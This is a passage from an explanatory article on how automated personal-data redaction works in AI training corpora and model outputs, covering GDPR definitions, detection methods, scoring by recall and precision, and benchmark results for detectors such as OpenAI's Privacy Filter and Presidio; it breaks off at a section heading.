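# Reliability of automated personal-data redaction in AI training corpora and outputs

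## How automated redaction works and how its errors are counted

Automated redaction uses software to find personal data in text or images and remove, blur or replace it. AI developers apply it to the web pages, photographs and chat logs used to train their models, and to the models' answers. Training corpora contain billions of documents, far more than people could read, so developers rely on a detector, a program that marks the parts of a text or image it classifies as personal data. Any personal data the detector misses stays in, and the measured amount depends a good deal on what one counts.

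### What the law covers and what detectors look for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data in *CHAPTER I General provisions* as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human rather than a company. A name or an identity number can identify someone, as can facts about their body, finances, culture or social position. The European Commission's *Data protection explained* says the term covers only living people and includes details that identify a person only when combined.

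The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example of such a combination in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Several people on a street wear black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one person in a suit has a dog. Neither detail identifies anybody on its own, but together they single out one person on that street, so they can amount to personal data.

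Detectors look for personally identifiable information (PII), which in practice means a list of types, and no detector has a category for a detail such as black suits. The Privacy Filter, a free text detector from OpenAI (2026), has eight types: names of private persons, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, the catalogue of an open-source detector, lists more types, including the identity and tax numbers of about a dozen countries.

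A detector that looks only for listed types of identifier can miss much of what needs masking. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), annotators went through 1,268 cases of the European Court of Human Rights and marked what an editor would have to mask to hide who each case was about. Of 155,006 mentions, they classed 4.4 per cent as direct identifiers, such as a full name, which can identify a person on their own. Another 63 per cent were indirect identifiers, such as a date, an employer or a town, which can identify a person only in combination. A detector that caught all the direct identifiers but no indirect ones would have found between 6 and 7 per cent of the mentions that needed masking. Most real detectors do better because they also look for dates and places. But indirect identifiers have no fixed set of types (a profession, a physical trait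 or a political opinion can be one), so a longer list would catch more of them but still miss some.

De-identification removes identifiers but guarantees nothing further, whereas anonymisation leaves data in which nobody can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB asks that the likelihood of identification be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for every person in the dataset. If some people remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless its holder treats the identifiable and anonymous parts separately.

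The legal definition of personal data may change. The European Commission has proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person. The regulators object that this would narrow the law's scope, according to the National Law Review. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the present definition, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

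### One sentence and one photograph

Redaction starts with detection. In OpenAI's example, its detector, the Privacy Filter, is given the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St. Call him at 123 456 7890." It returns three spans, which are continuous stretches of text marked as single items. Each span has a start, an end and a type, in this case person, address and phone number. A person or a rule then decides what to do with the spans. The Privacy Filter leaves this decision to the surrounding system, which may mask the span, replace it, raise an alert or send the text to a human reviewer. The last step is replacement. With OpenAI's default labels, the sentence becomes "PRIVATE_PERSON lives at PRIVATE_ADDRESS. Call him at PRIVATE_PHONE."

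The word "him" is still there, but it does little harm. If the text had continued with "He is the only vet on the island," the detector would have left that sentence in because it contains nothing on the list, and every islander would know who it was about.

A photograph might show the same man, Morgan, at his front door, with a neighbour half turned away behind him. A face detector returns rectangles, each with a position, a size and a score for how strongly its contents resemble a face. The software blurs faces that score above a cut-off chosen by the operator, say 0.5. Morgan's face scores 0.97 and the neighbour's profile 0.41, so only Morgan's is blurred. The brass house number beside the door also stays sharp, because the detector detects only faces. Anyone who recognises the house or Morgan's coat can still identify him.

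### How detectors find things

The oldest method is pattern matching with regular expressions, which describe the format of a string, such as three digits, a space, three digits, a space and four digits. It works well for data with a rigid format, and some formats include a checksum that rules out most accidental matches. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, the specification of a card detector, requires 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test. This test doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up; the total must be a multiple of 10. One random string in ten still passes, so many detectors also look for nearby context words such as "card". US social security numbers have no checksum, so Presidio relies on pattern and context alone to detect them.

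Names follow no fixed pattern beyond a capital letter, so developers find them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the surrounding text. The Privacy Filter gives each token one of 33 labels. One label means "background", and the other 32 combine one of eight categories with the token's position, which can be the start, middle or end of a span, or a whole span by itself. A second step then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so that, for example, no span ends without having begun. Users can adjust this step to mark more or less text. Other models, such as the GLiNER family, score whole spans instead of single tokens and accept category names as input.

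A third approach instructs a general language model to "list everything in this document that could identify the patient." Ordinary software then finds the listed strings in the text and removes them. Such a model can in principle follow a rule like "leave the judge's name but hide the witness's", which no pattern can express. But it needs more computation, which matters at the scale of a corpus. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) timed several designs on 100 documents and found a median of 0.2 milliseconds per document for regular expressions and about 38 for Presidio, which combines patterns with named-entity recognition. At those speeds, processing 100 million similar documents one after another on the same machine would take less than six hours with regular expressions and about 43 days with Presidio. Instructed language models are generally slower than either.

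Face detectors are neural networks that examine an image at many positions and sizes and propose a box wherever the pixels resemble a face. Several boxes usually cover the same face, so a clean-up step keeps the one with the highest score. The network locates faces without recognising whose they are, and it does not detect people seen from behind.

Most working systems mix methods. *Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for Greek hospital notes that uses rules, two kinds of neural recogniser, lists of Greek hospitals and places, and a dictionary of medical terms that protects drug names from removal.

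### What takes the place of the original

Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* offers most of the usual options for redacting text. Deletion removes the item and often leaves the sentence ungrammatical. A placeholder such as PERSON keeps the sentence readable and shows where an item was removed. Masking overwrites some or all characters with asterisks. Hashing turns the item into a fixed code, so the same phone number always yields the same code and an analyst can still link records. But there are few enough possible phone numbers that an attacker can hash them all and compare the results, unless the tool mixes in a secret value. Encryption lets whoever holds the key restore the original. Reversible placeholders similarly let people who send documents to an outside chatbot recover the original values. The tool studied in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi,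 2026) keeps the real values on the user's machine and puts them back into the chatbot's answer.

Replacing names with realistic substitutes helps hide any real names the system misses. If every "Ben Morgan" becomes a "Paul Hughes", a missed name looks like another invented one, whereas it would stand out among placeholders. The drawback is that substitutes also hide cases where the system replaces something that isn't a person's name. When the Morpheus engine mistook the name of a drug, or of a disease named after its discoverer, for a person's name, it inserted a fictional name, and nothing in the text marked the replacement.

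In images, redaction tools usually blur the detected region, but they can also black it out or replace a face with a synthetic one. A weak blur can leave a face recognisable.

### The three places where developers redact

Developers can use the same detector at different stages of a model's life. They can run it over the corpus before training, when a miss is hard to undo because the trained model may retain the item (memorisation) and later reproduce it. They can also run it over users' conversations before reusing them for training, evaluation or analysis. Chat logs are in one respect harder to redact than web pages, because people write about their illnesses and relatives in detail and seldom in full sentences. OpenAI lists both preparing training corpora and cleaning logs among the intended uses of its filter.

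The last place to redact personal data is the model's answer. An output filter checks the text before the user sees it, so it must finish in the time the user is willing to wait. It can catch an item that earlier steps missed, but the item remains in the model. Wrongly removing an item also matters more here than in a corpus of billions of documents, where one lost phone number makes no difference. If the user asks for a museum's phone number and the filter blanks it, the filter has spoiled the answer.

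### Recall, precision and the unit of counting

A detector can miss something it should have marked, or mark something it should have left. Two ratios measure this:

- recall = hits / (hits + misses), the share of the personal data present that the detector finds;
- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of what it marks that really is personal data.

Neither precision nor recall is informative alone. A program that blacks out every page has perfect recall, and one that marks only a single obvious email address has perfect precision. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Because a miss usually harms privacy more than a false alarm does, some researchers prefer F2, which gives recall double weight and is calculated as 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

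This example uses three short messages. The first is the sentence about Ben Morgan, the second is "Ask May Okoro to bring Ben Morgan the Parkinson leaflet", and the third is "May Okoro is at lunch". An imaginary detector handles them as follows.

| Message | Item | What the detector marks | Words found | Words missed | False alarms (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben Morgan | all of it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
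| 1 | 12 3rd St. | all of it | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 123 456 7890 | all of it | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | May Okoro | "Okoro" only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Ben Morgan | all of it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Parkinson (the disease) | all of it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | May Okoro | nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 |

From this one set of results one can report recall anywhere between 0.33 and 0.83.

| Unit | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
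|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (tokens) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Spans, any overlap counts | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Spans, exact match only | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Documents with nothing missed | 1 | 2 | – | 0.33 | – | – |
| Persons with every mention masked | 1 | 1 | – | 0.50 | – | – |

Token and exact-span scores can differ widely. On a collection of program code containing passwords, OpenAI's filter had an F1 of 0.84 by tokens and 0.62 by spans, largely because it found the secrets but marked their boundaries incorrectly. Exact matching is too harsh for redaction when the only error is a stray comma, so *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) recommends reporting exact and overlap scores together. Overlap scoring is too lenient if the part left unredacted is a surname. In images, evaluators usually count a face as found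 if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area the two cover.

Counting by document is stricter, because a single miss makes the whole document a failure. In *Redacting Personal Data*, the regular expressions caught 800 of 900 values, a recall of 88.9 per cent, but the 100 they missed were the names of references, one in each of the 100 documents, so no document was fully redacted. Longer documents are also more likely to contain a miss. Beskorovainyi's synthetic English documents hold about 26 values each, and one of the better tools found 95.4 per cent of the identity and account numbers and 88.9 per cent of the names, addresses and organisations. If misses fell at random, about 88 per cent of documents of average length would be expected to keep at least part of a value. The measured share was 83.5 per cent.

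Counting the documents that keep at least one identifier may not be the fairest measure. Morpheus removed 96.6 per cent of the identifiers in 500 synthetic notes, but 42 per cent of the notes kept at least one. Most of the remaining identifiers were the hospital's name or address, and no patient's own full name, phone number or date of birth survived. Pilán and colleagues argue for a measure close to the count by person. They treat an identifier as protected only if the detector has masked every mention of it in a document, because a single missed mention reveals it to a reader. They also report direct and indirect identifiers separately.

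All these figures compare the detector with labels made by people, who do not always agree. In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to redact documents. The participants matched the benchmark's labels on 89.4 per cent of the items it treats as sensitive in any setting, but on only 47.7 per cent of those whose sensitivity depends on context. For the second group, recall therefore reflects the labellers' choices as much as the software's accuracy.

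### The arithmetic of scale

A recall of 98 per cent is high for text. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) collects published recall figures for medical notes, a much-studied kind of text, and they range from 86 to 99.6 per cent. But even at 98 per cent recall, a corpus with 100 million mentions of personal data still keeps 2 million of them.

An individual is fully protected only if the system redacts every mention of them. At a recall of 0.98, if a corpus mentions someone ten times and misses are independent, the chance of this is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82. Nearly one person in five would therefore have at least one mention exposed. With 34 mentions, the chance of full protection falls to about half. For people with ten mentions, it is only 22 per cent at the bottom of the medical range, a recall of 0.86, and 96 per cent at the top.

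Misses are not independent, however. A detector that misses a name once tends to miss it again, because the cause is still there at the next mention. OpenAI warns that its filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) points to names that are also ordinary words, places or dates, such as May, Jordan and Brown, and to earlier findings of demographic bias in name detectors. Sometimes the cause is a bug. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a tool that sorts job applications, found that a middle initial defeated name detection completely, so "Ada K. Lovelace" produced no match.

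Suppose the 100 million mentions belong to 10 million people with ten mentions each. Overall recall is 0.98 in every row below, so the detector leaves 2 million mentions exposed in each case.

| How the misses fall | People exposed at least once | Exposed mentions for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.83 million | mostly one |
| Recall of 0.1 for 2 per cent of people, about 0.998 for the rest | 0.40 million | about nine for half of them, one for the others |
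| Entirely on 2 per cent of people | 0.20 million | ten |

Assuming that errors are independent therefore overstates how many people a detector fails and understates how badly it fails some of them. Redaction hardly protects a person whose name the detector cannot recognize, so average recall is the wrong measure for that person. A model is also more likely to memorize a name that survives redaction ten times than one that survives once. Under the EDPB's test, this small group matters as much as the large one.

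The clustering is not complete, because the form of a mention also affects whether a tool detects it. One of the tools in Beskorovainyi's comparison masked a full name but missed the same name in a signature, or in a short form after a title. His own tool therefore masks every mention of a name once it has found one. This removes scattered misses, but it cannot help when the detector never finds the name.

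Adding a second detector helps less when it tends to miss the same identifiers as the first. Two detectors that each miss 2 per cent of identifiers would together miss 0.04 per cent if their errors were unrelated. Rorris and colleagues tested a second check on the 271 identifiers their engine had missed, and it flagged two. Most of the others were hospital names and similar items the check was not designed to find. But it also missed three street addresses that it was designed to catch, because it used the same address rule as the engine.

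## Benchmark scores of text detectors

OpenAI's Privacy Filter achieves the 98 per cent recall used in the examples above on one well-known benchmark. A benchmark is a collection of texts in which people or programs have already marked the personal data. A detector's score measures how closely its marks match those labels, and it varies widely between benchmarks. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, applied the same matching rule throughout and found that the filter had an F1 of 0.86 on one benchmark and 0.46 on another. Some of that gap comes from differences in the texts and some from differences in what each benchmark's makers chose to label.

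### How researchers build and score a benchmark

Much of the early work used medical notes. *Redacting Personal Data* traces this work from Scrub, a 1996 program that combined patterns with lists of known names, to a 2014 shared task in which systems mixing rules with statistical models often ranked near the top. Pilán and colleagues' Text Anonymization Benchmark uses court judgments instead and also labels indirect identifiers. All its texts come from one court and share its style, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a detector works on other kinds of text.

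Most common benchmarks are synthetic, because labelling by hand is slow and researchers can seldom publish real personal data. A program or a language model writes the text, inserts invented names and numbers, and labels where it put them. Brynjólfsson and colleagues compare three popular benchmarks, AI4Privacy, NVIDIA's Nemotron-PII and Gretel's financial documents. Each contains thousands of samples, but the median number of labelled items per sample is three in AI4Privacy, seven in Nemotron-PII and six in Gretel's documents, while a real tax form or medical record may contain a hundred.

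Invented data also tend to follow patterns. While building their own benchmark, Brynjólfsson and colleagues found that language models reused a few surnames, wrote phone numbers with the fictional 555 exchange and produced sequences such as 123456. They noticed the same patterns in many other benchmarks. A detector trained on such data may score well partly because the test data contain the same patterns.

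The evaluator takes a part of the dataset that the detector has not seen in training and maps the dataset's types to the detector's types. The evaluator then runs the detector and counts hits, misses and false alarms under one of the matching rules described earlier. The mapping can change the result substantially. For AI4Privacy, OpenAI merged twelve types, including passports, tax numbers and bank accounts, into its "account number" category. It excluded types for which its filter has no category, so missing them does not lower the filter's score.

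### How the Privacy Filter decides

OpenAI released the Privacy Filter in April 2026. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. OpenAI first trained it as an ordinary language model, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token. The company then replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that assigns labels, and changed the attention mechanism so that each token can draw on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it. Finally, OpenAI trained the model on labelled text, part public and part synthetic, and used a GPT-5 family model to label the public data that had no labels.

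The filter gives each token a score for each of the 33 labels described earlier. Constrained Viterbi decoding then picks the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels for the whole text.

Suppose a message ends with "Ben Morgan". The model gives "Ben" a probability of 0.55 of starting a name, 0.40 of being a whole name and 0.05 of being background. It gives "Morgan" a probability of 0.45 of being background, 0.35 of ending a name and 0.20 of being a whole name. Choosing the most likely label for each word separately would produce a name that starts but never ends, so the decoder considers only valid sequences. "Start, end" scores 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.19, "whole name, background" scores 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, and the other valid sequences score much lower. The decoder therefore marks both words as one name.

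The decoder also has six adjustable numbers that make it easier or harder to open a span, continue it, close it or stay in the background. Together they set the operating point, the balance between recall and precision, so a published score applies to only one setting of them. If the model gives "May" a probability of 0.45 of being a name and 0.55 of being background, the decoder does not mask it. If a user multiplies the score for opening a span by 1.3, the 0.45 rises to 0.585 and the decoder masks the word, but it will also mask more mentions of the month.

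### OpenAI's own results

| Benchmark | Precision (tokens) | Recall (tokens) | F1 (tokens) | F1 (exact spans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected labels | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.942 |
| CredData (passwords and keys in code) | 0.747 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.617 |
| SPY, before fine-tuning | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 | – |
| SPY, after fine-tuning on 10 per cent of its training data | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 | – |

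These figures date from April 2026, and OpenAI repeated them when it reissued the model card that August. PII-Masking-300k is AI4Privacy's synthetic dataset in six European languages, with about 47,700 test examples. OpenAI did not train on the rest of the dataset. Results are fairly even across the languages and weakest in Dutch.

OpenAI found that many of the filter's apparent errors were errors in the dataset's labels, and it corrected these in two rounds. In the first, it used rules to remove labels from placeholders such as "Unknown" and to settle cases in which the same string had two different types. Both rows in the table include this clean-up. In the second, GPT-5.4 reviewed every span that the filter had marked and the dataset had not. It classified about 10,000 of them, in some 8,000 examples (roughly one in six), as personal data that the dataset's makers had missed. Human reviewers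 checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent.

OpenAI also asked the model to review labelled spans that the filter had missed. The model agreed with people on only 85 per cent of these, so OpenAI left the labels unchanged. The correction therefore consists almost entirely of reclassifying false alarms as acceptable, which raises precision by nearly three points but barely changes recall. It also could not find personal data that neither the filter nor the dataset's labels had marked. Such items are not counted as misses, so true recall on these texts may be somewhat below 0.98.

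In its announcement, OpenAI describes the filter's performance on the corrected benchmark as state of the art but gives no scores for competing detectors on the same labels. The corrections are based only on items this filter marked, so a fair comparison would also require reviewing the unlabelled items that each competitor found.

Independent evidence supports the complaint about the labels. Acharya and Shrestha (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking*, audited the English part of an earlier AI4Privacy release with 200,000 examples. Using simple patterns, they found 1,150 items that the reference answers had left unmasked, including 558 email addresses and 198 phone numbers. They also counted 225 different tags, some of them duplicates and some meaningless. The 1,150 omissions are few compared with the total of 385,284 tags, but patterns can find only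 data with a rigid format, and nobody knows how many names the reference answers miss.

On CredData, the filter finds nearly all the secrets, but a quarter of the tokens it marks are not secrets. Program code contains many sample passwords and random-looking strings that resemble real keys.

On SPY, a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, the filter's F1 is 0.545 without adaptation. Training on 1 per cent of SPY's training data raises it to 0.879, and training on half raises it to 0.983. OpenAI attributes the low starting score to two features of SPY. Its labels cover only the person who asks the question, so if a patient mentions her brother by name and the filter marks his name, that counts as a false alarm. SPY also contains unusual kinds of account number, which lower recall. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning SPY's labelling rules rather than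 from better detection.

Fine-tuning trained the filter to follow SPY's conventions, including leaving other people's names in the text. For a developer who wants to protect those people too, the original version may be safer despite its lower score. Its recall of 0.795 is a more serious problem, because it missed about one labelled token in five.

### The same filter on other benchmarks

Uppala ran the filter without adaptation on 32 benchmarks and compared it with other detectors. The table covers six synthetic datasets, all English or mostly English, scored on exact spans. GPT-4o is a general language model that was prompted to list all the personal data in each text.

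| Benchmark | Filter: precision | Filter: recall | Filter: F1 | Presidio: F1 | GLiNER: F1 | GPT-4o: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (PII-Masking-300k) | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron-PII | 0.464 | 0.704 | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Gretel (finance) | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
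| SPY (medical) | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| SPY (legal) | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

The first row covers the same detector and dataset as OpenAI's figure of 0.926, but the result is seven points lower. Uppala tested 2,000 examples instead of the full test set and does not mention OpenAI's clean-up of the labels. Either difference could contribute to the gap, as could the way each evaluator translated the types.

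The Privacy Filter scores highest on the first three sets and GPT-4o on the other three. On SPY, GLiNER also outscores the filter. Scores for a single type of personal data also vary between sets. The filter's F1 for names is 0.78 on AI4Privacy but 0.39 on the customer-support messages. Its F1 for email addresses, which have a fixed format, is 0.98 on those same messages.

The most worrying number in the table for privacy is the recall of 0.49 on financial documents. According to Uppala, the filter finds account and card numbers in these documents but misses employers and descriptions of benefits. OpenAI did not give the filter a category for employers, so missing them is consistent with its design, but an employer's name can still help to identify a person named in the document.

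The filter found only 28 per cent of the people in the English part of MultiCoNER, a benchmark of names in encyclopaedic text. A similar mismatch probably explains part of this result, because OpenAI trained the filter to mark private persons and leave public figures alone, and encyclopaedias are mostly about public figures. Uppala instead attributes the low score to the unfamiliar kind of text.

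Uppala also reports that an older multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, outperforms the Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy after fine-tuning on just 500 labelled examples, with an F1 of 0.888. The comparison is not quite fair, because Uppala required exact boundaries from the Privacy Filter but accepted any overlap from XLM-RoBERTa. On medical SPY, XLM-RoBERTa reached only 0.477 with all 3,592 training examples, whereas OpenAI's fine-tuned filter reached 0.983 on SPY as a whole. Uppala trained for three passes over the data and OpenAI for up to 39, which may be the main reason for the gap. OpenAI also scored tokens rather than spans.

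### RedactionBench

RedactionBench (Brynjólfsson et al., 2026) tests detectors on longer and more varied documents. Its 200 documents are each of a different kind, from birth certificates and leases to psychotherapy notes and server logs, and some run to ten pages. The researchers based 101 on real documents and generated the other 99, mainly emails, code and logs. Language models wrote much of the content, so even the documents based on real ones largely describe invented people.

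The benchmark rests on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that whether information is sensitive depends on who shares it with whom and under what norms. A phone number in a public directory differs from the same number in a medical record. The researchers therefore used two labels. "Mandatory" items need redaction in any setting, "contextual" items may or may not, and everything else is safe text. They score the result with a formula of their own:

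R-Score = coverage of mandatory items / (number of mandatory items + contextual penalties + false-alarm penalties)

A mandatory item contributes the share of its characters that the detector masks. A contextual item adds a penalty only if the detector masks part of it, and the penalty is the share left visible. A false alarm adds 1, or 2 if it covers an entire gap of three or more characters between labelled items.

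For example, a letter has four mandatory items, and a detector masks three completely and half of the fourth, which gives 3.5. It also masks 80 per cent of one contextual item, for a penalty of 0.2, and a few characters of harmless text, for a penalty of 1. The R-Score is 3.5 / (4 + 0.2 + 1) = 0.67.

In a document that has mandatory items, a detector can fully mask or fully ignore contextual items without changing its score. This is sensible where people disagree about the right answer, but a detector could score a perfect 1 while leaving in every contextual detail, and those details may be enough to identify someone. The score also combines missed items and false alarms. A detector that finds two of four mandatory items with no false alarms scores 0.5, and so does one that finds all four with four false alarms, although only the first has exposed someone.

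The benchmark covered 35 models. The large general models were told to edit each document using file-editing tools, which worked better than a plain request. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest mean score, 0.71, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.66. The Privacy Filter scored 0.58, the highest of the specialised detectors, and the best GLiNER model scored 0.47. A detector that AI4Privacy itself trained for English text scored 0.27.

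Average scores also hide the Privacy Filter's weak spots. The filter averaged 0.68 on ordinary prose and forms but only 0.23 on software logs, and it scored 0.31 or less on a fifth of all documents.

### What people agree on

The 85 participants in Brynjólfsson and colleagues' study lived in the United States and had university degrees but no special training in redaction. On the 48 documents used for comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, the participants 0.77 and the Privacy Filter 0.64. These scores do not establish that machines redact better than people. The human score comes from a character-by-character majority vote among participants who saw about 25 lines at a time and did not know how the researchers would score them. They lost points mainly by masking too much or drawing boundaries loosely, neither of which exposes anyone. The 48 documents also exclude the code and logs on which GPT-5.4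 did much worse.

The participants masked most of the mandatory items and left 94.1 per cent of the safe text unmasked. They masked 47.7 per cent of the contextual items, as noted earlier, but this is not an error rate because the labels allow either choice. Some participants masked nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any. Two participants chosen at random disagreed about a contextual item 33 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for mandatory items and 10 per cent for safe text.

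Some participants started with text that already contained redactions, whether correct or not. When these redactions were closer to the benchmark's labels, the participants' final versions tended to be closer too, although the relationship was weak. People who review a detector's output may likewise tend to accept what it has already marked.

### From a perfect score to nearly zero

*Redacting Personal Data* reports a test on 100 synthetic CVs with 900 items of personal data to remove and 600 business terms to keep. Presidio and two hybrids that combined patterns with name recognition removed all 900 items and kept all 600 terms. Only the regular expressions fell short, removing 88.9 per cent of the personal data because they missed referees' names.

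The perfect score is based on much less evidence than the figure of 900 items implies. All the CVs follow one template and average 523 characters. Each begins with a line stating whose CV it is, and every design reads that line and deletes the name wherever it occurs. The same people wrote the generator and the patterns for phone numbers and addresses. The software had to discover only the referees' names, which the generator drew from a list of five, so the three successful designs recognised the same five names about twenty times each, always in the same place.

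The designs also needed fixes to score this well. The name recogniser took "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person, so the developers added a list of words to ignore. They also trimmed detected names that ran on into the next line. Such fixes are good practice, but a test on the same template cannot show whether they work on other text. The paper limits its claim to this corpus and predicts that all the designs will miss some personal data in real text. The finding about regular expressions is more likely to hold elsewhere, because no pattern can recognise an unfamiliar name.

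*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. Jha merged ten public datasets into one corpus of 2.4 million text sequences with 48 entity types and tested eight systems on a sample of 1,398 sequences. A detection counted only if it had the exact span and the right type. Presidio scored highest, with an F1 of 0.14. Jha concludes that detectors work only in the domain they were trained for.

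The headline figure overstates how well his data support that conclusion. The largest type in the sample, at 26 per cent of items, is accounting entries from company reports, such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data. Organisations, companies and miscellaneous names make up another 14 per cent. The "person" type includes gender, height and eye colour as well as names, so a detector that looks for names will miss much of it.

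Some individual results are also odd. Presidio's F1 is 0.13 for email addresses, which even a simple pattern can usually find, and zero for credit cards, perhaps because many of the invented numbers fail the checksum that Presidio applies. A model called Piiranha scored 0.05 overall, although its makers had trained it on one of the ten datasets, which supplies nearly a quarter of the records. The cause is more likely a mismatch in how the datasets and the detectors label types of personal data or mark where each item starts and ends, since a lack of relevant training cannot explain the score.

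The scoring rule also matters. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that rewrite a text with placeholders in place of personal data. It used 1,000 synthetic AI4Privacy examples and scored each result twice, once accepting any placeholder and once requiring the right type. For one version of the model Mixtral, recall was 0.83 under the first rule and 0.55 under the second. The 0.83 figure is the relevant one for privacy, because labelling a surname as an organisation hides it just as well.

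The language model with the highest recall, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek, scored 0.981. A much smaller conventional name recogniser, also trained for the task, scored 0.982, though with lower precision. GPT-4, which was given examples but not trained for the task, reached 0.90. Several figures differ between the paper's text and its tables, so small differences in score deserve little weight.

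Accuracy can make a poor detector look good, because most words in a text are not personal data and leaving them unmarked counts as correct. In the same study, the model FalconMamba missed more than half of the personal data but still had an accuracy of 88 per cent.

### What a score supports

A benchmark can show that one detector does better than another on the same texts, with the same labels and matching rule, but it does not measure a detector's recall in general. Presidio removed every item from the synthetic CVs, yet its F1 was 0.43 on AI4Privacy, 0.27 on medical SPY and 0.14 on PIIBench. A developer who reported only the CV result would be accurate about the CVs but would not show how well Presidio works on a corpus of web pages.

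Label errors limit how finely detectors can be compared, even on a single benchmark. Correcting the labels in PII-Masking-300k changed the Privacy Filter's precision by 2.8 points, so a one-point gap between two detectors on the uncorrected data is weak evidence that one is better.

Higher scores would not settle what counts as personal data. Two people in the RedactionBench study disagreed about one contextual item in three, so a detector that matched one of them perfectly would match the other on only two contextual items in three. This limit does not apply to clear-cut items such as passwords. Brynjólfsson and colleagues think that scores above the human score of 0.77 are possible and desirable.

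Developers get the most useful score by testing a detector on a labelled sample of their own data, which OpenAI recommends doing before relying on its filter. If the filter finds 980 of 1,000 labelled mentions, its recall is probably between 97.1 and 98.9 per cent, assuming that misses are independent. But if it misses almost all mentions of the names of 2 per cent of people, a random sample of 1,000 mentions would include only about 20 of theirs, and overall recall could still be 98 per cent. The developer has to test those names separately to find such a failure.

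## Controlled tests of what text detectors miss

A benchmark score averages easy and hard cases, so a detector can fail badly on one kind of text or name with little effect on its score. Researchers look for such failures with controlled tests. They change one feature, such as the words around a phone number or the origin of a name, and keep the rest as similar as they can. If recall drops, the changed feature is the likely cause.

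### Clues around the item

OpenAI tested how much its Privacy Filter relies on surrounding words. It prompted GPT models to write three sets of about 1,200 short English examples. In one set, the type of data is named just before the item, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". In another, it is named just after, and the third set contains only the items.

| Type | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
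|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Private web address | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Password or key | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All types | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

The filter finds nearly all email addresses because they contain an @ sign and a domain. Phone numbers have no such marker, so eleven digits in groups of three, three and five could equally be an order number or a customer reference, and there is no checksum to tell them apart. Formats also differ between countries. Garza and colleagues point out that a pattern for US phone numbers does not fit British ones.

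The filter may mistake some bare phone numbers for account numbers. This could explain why its precision for account numbers is 0.894 with a clue in front but 0.750 without one. Redaction would still remove these phone numbers, so the recall of 0.318 may understate how many the filter protects.

Recall for bare dates is low partly because OpenAI designed the filter to mark only dates that identify a person, and a date on its own identifies nobody. It is more worrying that the filter still misses half of the dates when the clue comes after them, because the sentence then makes the meaning plain. The filter can use that clue, since it processes each token with the text on both sides. It may miss these dates because OpenAI first trained the model to read from left to right, and people usually write the label before the value.

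The filter does worst on addresses, even when a clue comes before them, and OpenAI does not explain why. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.85 for addresses on AI4Privacy, so the filter can find many of them. The addresses in OpenAI's test presumably took less familiar forms.

The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because OpenAI reports two recall figures for English with the clue in front. The figure is 0.863 in this test but 0.956 in a separate comparison of languages, although both sets have 1,181 examples.

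### Clues far from the item

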